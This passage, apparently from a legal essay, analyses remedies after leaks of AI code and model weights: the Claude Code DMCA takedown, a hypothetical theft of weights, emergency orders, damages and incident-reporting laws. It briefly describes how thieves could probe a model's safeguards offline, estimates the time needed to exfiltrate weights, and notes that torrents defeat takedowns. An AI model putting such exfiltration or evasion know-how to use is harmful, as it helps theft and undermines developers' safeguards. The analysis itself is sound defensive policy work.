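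GitHub groups a project and all its forks (users' own copies) in one network. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) announced that a DMCA notice would cover forks only if it explicitly included them, as Anthropic's did. According to GitHub's public note on the case, quoted by the blog Security Point Break (2026), GitHub disabled the "entire network of 8.1K repositories" because the network contained more than 100 repositories and Anthropic had alleged that all or most of the forks infringed as much as the original. The note describes one notice applied to all the repositories, although some accounts speak of 8,100 notices.

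The network also contained forks of a repository that Anthropic itself had made public. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes a developer who lost a fork with no leaked code in it. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic narrowed its request within hours to one repository and 96 forks, about 1.2% of what GitHub had disabled. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said the company had not meant to affect the other forks. In a statement quoted by ForkLog, Anthropic said that GitHub had restored them.

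Anthropic had reason to expect this. GitHub (2025) had applied an earlier Anthropic notice to a network of 438 repositories and had treated Meta's LLaMA notice the same way. Bulk removals are also fairly common. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* reports that GitHub processed 2,661 notices in 2025, affecting 47,228 repositories, or about 18 per notice.

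There was some reason to act broadly, because GitHub could restore a lawful fork but nobody could recall a copy of the secret. In Posner's terms, wrongly removing a fork would do much less harm than leaving a copy up. But the broad notice achieved little that a narrow one would not have. A post on X linking to the code had drawn more than 33 million views, and IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* reports that people had also put the code on Gitlawb, a decentralised service that legal notices can't easily reach. A developer must also believe what it alleges. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* asks for complaints to be as specific as possible, and US law makes a sender liable for knowingly misrepresenting that material infringes.

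### The rewritten code

Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python overnight. The result, Claw-Code, was still online a month later. Copyright protects how a program is written, not what it does, so a takedown notice aimed at copies doesn't clearly cover a rewrite. In a traditional "clean room", one team studies the original and describes its functions, and a second team that has never seen the original writes the new program. AI tools blur that separation, and Jenkins suspects that Claw-Code is a derivative work, which Anthropic's copyright could cover. But Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code, so Anthropic may not own a copyright in much of it.

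Distillation is the nearest equivalent of a rewrite for a stolen model. A host looking for copies of the stolen file would miss the distilled model. The developer might still have a claim, because trade secret law also covers the use of a secret, but would have to prove where the new model came from.

### The first hours after a theft

Suppose a contractor copies a closed model's weights to a rented server on Friday night, then sells a copy to a rival company. The developer notices the transfer on Saturday. On Tuesday, an anonymous account posts the weights as a torrent.

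After a suspected leak, the developer first has to establish whether anyone copied the weights or only used the model. Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report in April 2026 that a small group in a private chat was using Anthropic's Mythos model without permission, having gained access partly through a member who worked for a contractor. That report concerned access, not copied weights. A developer can end unauthorised access by closing accounts and changing credentials, but if someone has already copied the weights, those steps only prevent another theft.

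A model's size can help its developer stop a theft. A trillion-weight model of 2,000 gigabytes is about 33,000 times as large as the Claude Code source map. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes nearly four and a half hours, so an alarm on large transfers could interrupt the theft. If the thief first compresses the weights to 500 gigabytes, the developer has just over an hour to stop the transfer.

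The law firm Venable's *When Proprietary Code Escapes* advises companies to contain a leak and preserve evidence before commenting publicly. The developer needs its access logs, its release records and a hash of each weight file, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. It should also ask the company that owns the rented server to keep its records, which that company may routinely delete. Wilson lost its privilege because it could not prove what precautions it had taken, and a developer will likewise have to prove that it guarded the weights.

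The table sets out the main steps and their limits.

| Step | What the developer must show | Whom it reaches | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving evidence, in the first hours | Nothing yet, but every later claim depends on it | Its own staff and companies willing to keep records | Missing logs and uncooperative foreign companies |
| Takedown notices, within days | A good-faith copyright claim and the location of the copy | Hosts that follow US copyright law | Torrents, decentralised hosts, altered copies |
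| Emergency order, within days | A probable trade secret, probable misappropriation and irreparable harm | Known holders and people acting with them | Anonymous holders and countries that will not enforce the order |
| Letters to likely recipients, within days | That the recipient learned the weights were stolen | Anyone with a known address | Anonymous holders, and everyone once the weights are generally known |
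| Claims over derived models, over months | That the model derives substantially from the stolen weights, and that its owner had reason to know | Its maker, and businesses that have been warned | Distilled models of uncertain origin, innocent users |
| Damages, over years | Misappropriation, and the owner's loss or the wrongdoer's gain | Defendants with money in reach | Poor, anonymous or state-backed thieves |

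### Notices to hosts

The developer can send the hosting sites hashes of the leaked weight files. The sites can then find exact copies, though not altered ones, without searching by name or disabling unrelated projects.

It is doubtful that copyright protects weights, but that may matter less for a takedown than for a lawsuit. Under US law, a user who objects to a removal can send a counter-notice, and the host then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. The user must give a name and address and accept a court's jurisdiction, which someone who anonymously posted stolen weights is unlikely to do. The removal may therefore stand without a court examining the copyright claim. This helps the developer, but it is a little troubling because the same procedure would remove a lawful model whose maker was afraid to object.

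A takedown notice can get a torrent's listing removed from a website, but people who already have the file can go on sharing it. Some groups have organised to keep models available this way. PyTorchKR's *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members' site that gives credit at four times the basic rate to anyone who shares a model with only one remaining copy. Another site, Pirate Face, advertises torrents that "can never be taken down". Both sites are for openly published models, but the same methods would work for stolen ones.

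The effect of removing leaked weights from the main hosts again depends on the model's size. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up 2,000 gigabytes, more than twice as much as LibreAGI's entire public catalogue at the end of November 2026 (33 entries totalling about 936 gigabytes). Few hobbyists will store and share a file that large for strangers, so removal could considerably reduce the number of copies of the biggest models. For a small model that fits on a laptop, removal would mostly make the file harder for casual users to find.

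### Emergency orders

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side. The order initially lasts up to 14 days, after which the developer needs a preliminary injunction. Irreparable harm should be easy to show against the contractor, who is selling copies. It is harder to show against the rival, because under *Faiveley* a court might reason that a company using the weights for profit will keep them secret, and that money could make up for the developer's lost sales. The developer would have a stronger case if it could show that the rival has poor security or intends to publish the model. It could also ask the judge to count the harm to outsiders, as Posner's formula allows.

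If the contractor has the weights on a drive at home, even an order may come too late. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a federal judge order the seizure of property without warning the holder in extraordinary circumstances. Among other things, the owner must show that the holder has the property, would evade an ordinary order, and would hide or destroy the property if warned. The owner also must not have publicised its request. Seizure is suited to cases where the owner knows who has the weights and on which drive, but it can't stop weights from spreading by torrent.

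If the holder is anonymous, the developer can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a host or internet provider to identify them. Venable cites Twitter, which went to court in 2023 to identify whoever had posted its source code on GitHub. This takes time, and someone who used foreign services to hide their identity may never be found.

English injunctions can reach more people than American ones. In *Bloomsbury v News Group* (2003), the High Court granted an injunction against unnamed people, identified only as those who had taken unpublished copies of a Harry Potter novel and offered them to newspapers. English law can also punish an outsider who knows of an injunction and deliberately defeats its purpose, while the American rule generally requires the outsider to be acting with someone the order binds. A developer who can choose where to sue might therefore prefer London if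 the host or newspaper it wants to stop would obey an English judge. Neither country's order binds a server company in a third country unless a court there agrees to enforce it.

### Letters that remove an excuse

A letter can make an innocent recipient liable for any later use of the weights, so the developer should write quickly to rivals, hosting sites and companies that rent out computing power. The letter should describe the theft and include hashes of the weight files so that recipients can check their own files, but it should not say where to find the weights.

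These letters lose their legal force as the weights spread. In *Bunner*, the California court refused to impose liability on everyone who repeated public information knowing of its improper origin. A letter sent on Saturday, when only the contractor and the rival have copies, puts its recipient in a difficult position, but a letter sent a month after the torrent appears may have no legal effect on someone who downloads the weights.

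Publicizing a leak also has a drawback, because it can alert people that there is something to look for, as the order against WikiLeaks did. While only a few people have the weights, private letters are safer than a public statement. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights by torrent, a public statement alerts few new would-be thieves and can warn many businesses that would otherwise use the model without knowing it was leaked.

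### Models built from stolen weights

If the rival fine-tunes the stolen model and sells the result under its own name, the developer has to show that the new model derives substantially from the stolen one. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so an expert who can compare the files should see the resemblance. If the rival keeps its weights secret, the court could order an inspection on the rival's machines, under rules like those for inspecting source code.

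Distillation leaves much weaker evidence, since two models could give similar answers because they were trained on similar data. The developer would need records of the rival running the stolen model, or a former employee willing to testify. Even then, a judge would have to decide how much of the new model's value came from the theft.

A judge could stop a rival from using the leaked model until the rival would have developed a comparable one honestly, or order the rival to delete it. Neither order would retrieve copies held by customers. A customer who bought the model in good faith and built a product on it might only have to pay a royalty.

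### Damages

The Defend Trade Secrets Act allows a court to award the owner's losses and any further gain to the wrongdoer, plus additional damages of up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. Such an award is of little use against a contractor with few assets who has ruined a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so the rival is a better defendant.

American courts can sometimes hold a foreign company liable for taking trade secrets. Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, hired engineers from Motorola's Malaysian office, who took source code and thousands of documents with them. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), the Seventh Circuit let Motorola recover profits from Hytera's sales outside the United States because Hytera had promoted the products at American trade shows. But the ruling came seven years after Motorola sued, and Hytera was a large, identifiable company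 that did business in America. A criminal group or an intelligence service would be much harder to identify and hold liable.

### Protecting people other than the developer

Many of these remedies protect the developer's business without making the public safer. If the rival agrees to pay a royalty, the developer recovers some of its loss, but the rival still has a dangerous model that may lack the original safeguards. An early seizure protects both the developer and the public because it removes the copy. After the weights have spread, the developer may have little financial reason to continue legal action, even if it would make the public safer.

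People at risk from a leak still need to know about it. Anyone with the weights can look for ways around the model's safeguards on their own machines, unmonitored, then try them on the hosted version. The developer should therefore test and strengthen that version as promptly as it would replace a stolen password. After the Claude Code leak, security researchers similarly warned that attackers could use the leaked code to design malicious projects that would make the tool run harmful commands. PiunikaWeb also reported that attackers were targeting developers who had rushed to compile the code.

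Unlike the owner of a stolen document, the developer can also use its own copy to find out what the thief can do. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can run it on widely used programs and report the flaws privately before criminals find them. If the model gives significant help with biology, the developer can warn health authorities and companies that make DNA to order, which can check suspicious orders more carefully. These measures work against people no court can identify, but they cost money and may mean admitting that the model was more dangerous than the developer had said.

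Owners of large data centres could also look for customers running the stolen model. But customers may have good reasons to keep their work private, so the owners would need a narrow test, such as checking for files that match hashes of the stolen weights.

### Duties to secure weights and report theft

Trade secret law gives developers a reason to guard weights, since an owner who does not take reasonable measures to keep them secret loses its rights. But the rule works badly for public safety, because a careless developer can no longer use those rights to stop people who have its weights, even when doing so would protect the public. A direct duty of care, enforced by a regulator, would penalise carelessness without removing the developer's rights against a thief.

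Some such duties already exist. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to report certain incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But as enacted, the act counts a theft of weights as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The contractor's copying in the hypothetical would not by itself have triggered the reporting duty, so the state might learn of it only after someone was hurt. New York passed a similar law in December 2025 with a 72-hour reporting deadline.

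The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to maintain adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents promptly. Its voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, gives them five days to make an initial report of a serious security breach, including a leak of weights. This is better than California's rule because a regulator can still warn people after five days, though even five days seems long when a model is already circulating.

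Federal proposals in the United States are less settled. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill introduced on June 25 that would make developers report dangerous capabilities. Those reports would be useful, but they are different from reports of theft. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported on a draft that would create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. If Congress did this without adding its own rule on theft, even the states' limited reporting duties could disappear. The executive order of June 2 set up only a voluntary programme and, as Mills notes in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026), explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release.

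Developers should have to report facts, such as what was taken, when, and what the model can do. If they also had to hand over their lawyers' report on the theft, they could lose privilege in it, because most American courts reject selective waiver, the idea that a document shown to a regulator can stay privileged against everyone else. The regulator should have to keep the details confidential, as the Environmental Protection Agency did for a time with Monsanto's data. Developers would then have less reason to delay reporting for fear of helping other thieves or harming their legal claims.

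### The burden on smaller developers

The main objection to these duties is that they favour large firms, because good security has a high fixed cost. Suppose guarding weights properly costs $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but half the revenue of one earning $40 million. The smaller company might have to leave the market or rent secure computers from a larger competitor. Large developers might therefore welcome the duties, which would cost them little and remove some of their rivals.

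Lawmakers can reduce the problem with exemptions, but it makes more sense to base these on what a model can do than on the size of its developer. California's duty to publish security practices applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, yet a thief looking for a dangerous model may prefer a small company with poor security. The European code partly bases its security commitment on capability, by exempting a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. This spares many small developers, and guarding such a model would usually do little for public safety.

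Reporting a theft costs far less than preventing one, so the case for exempting small companies from a reporting duty is weaker than the case for exempting them from security requirements. A government could also help small developers investigate a breach or pay for shared secure facilities, though a facility holding many models would attract more capable thieves.

Developers who publish their weights worry that a duty to keep weights secure could become a ban on releasing them. The European code avoids this by ending the security commitment once a developer makes the weights available for download, so a company can guard a model while testing it and publish it afterward. A legislature that wants to stop companies from publishing certain models should do so in a separate rule, where developers can challenge the evidence of danger and courts can examine the restriction on speech.
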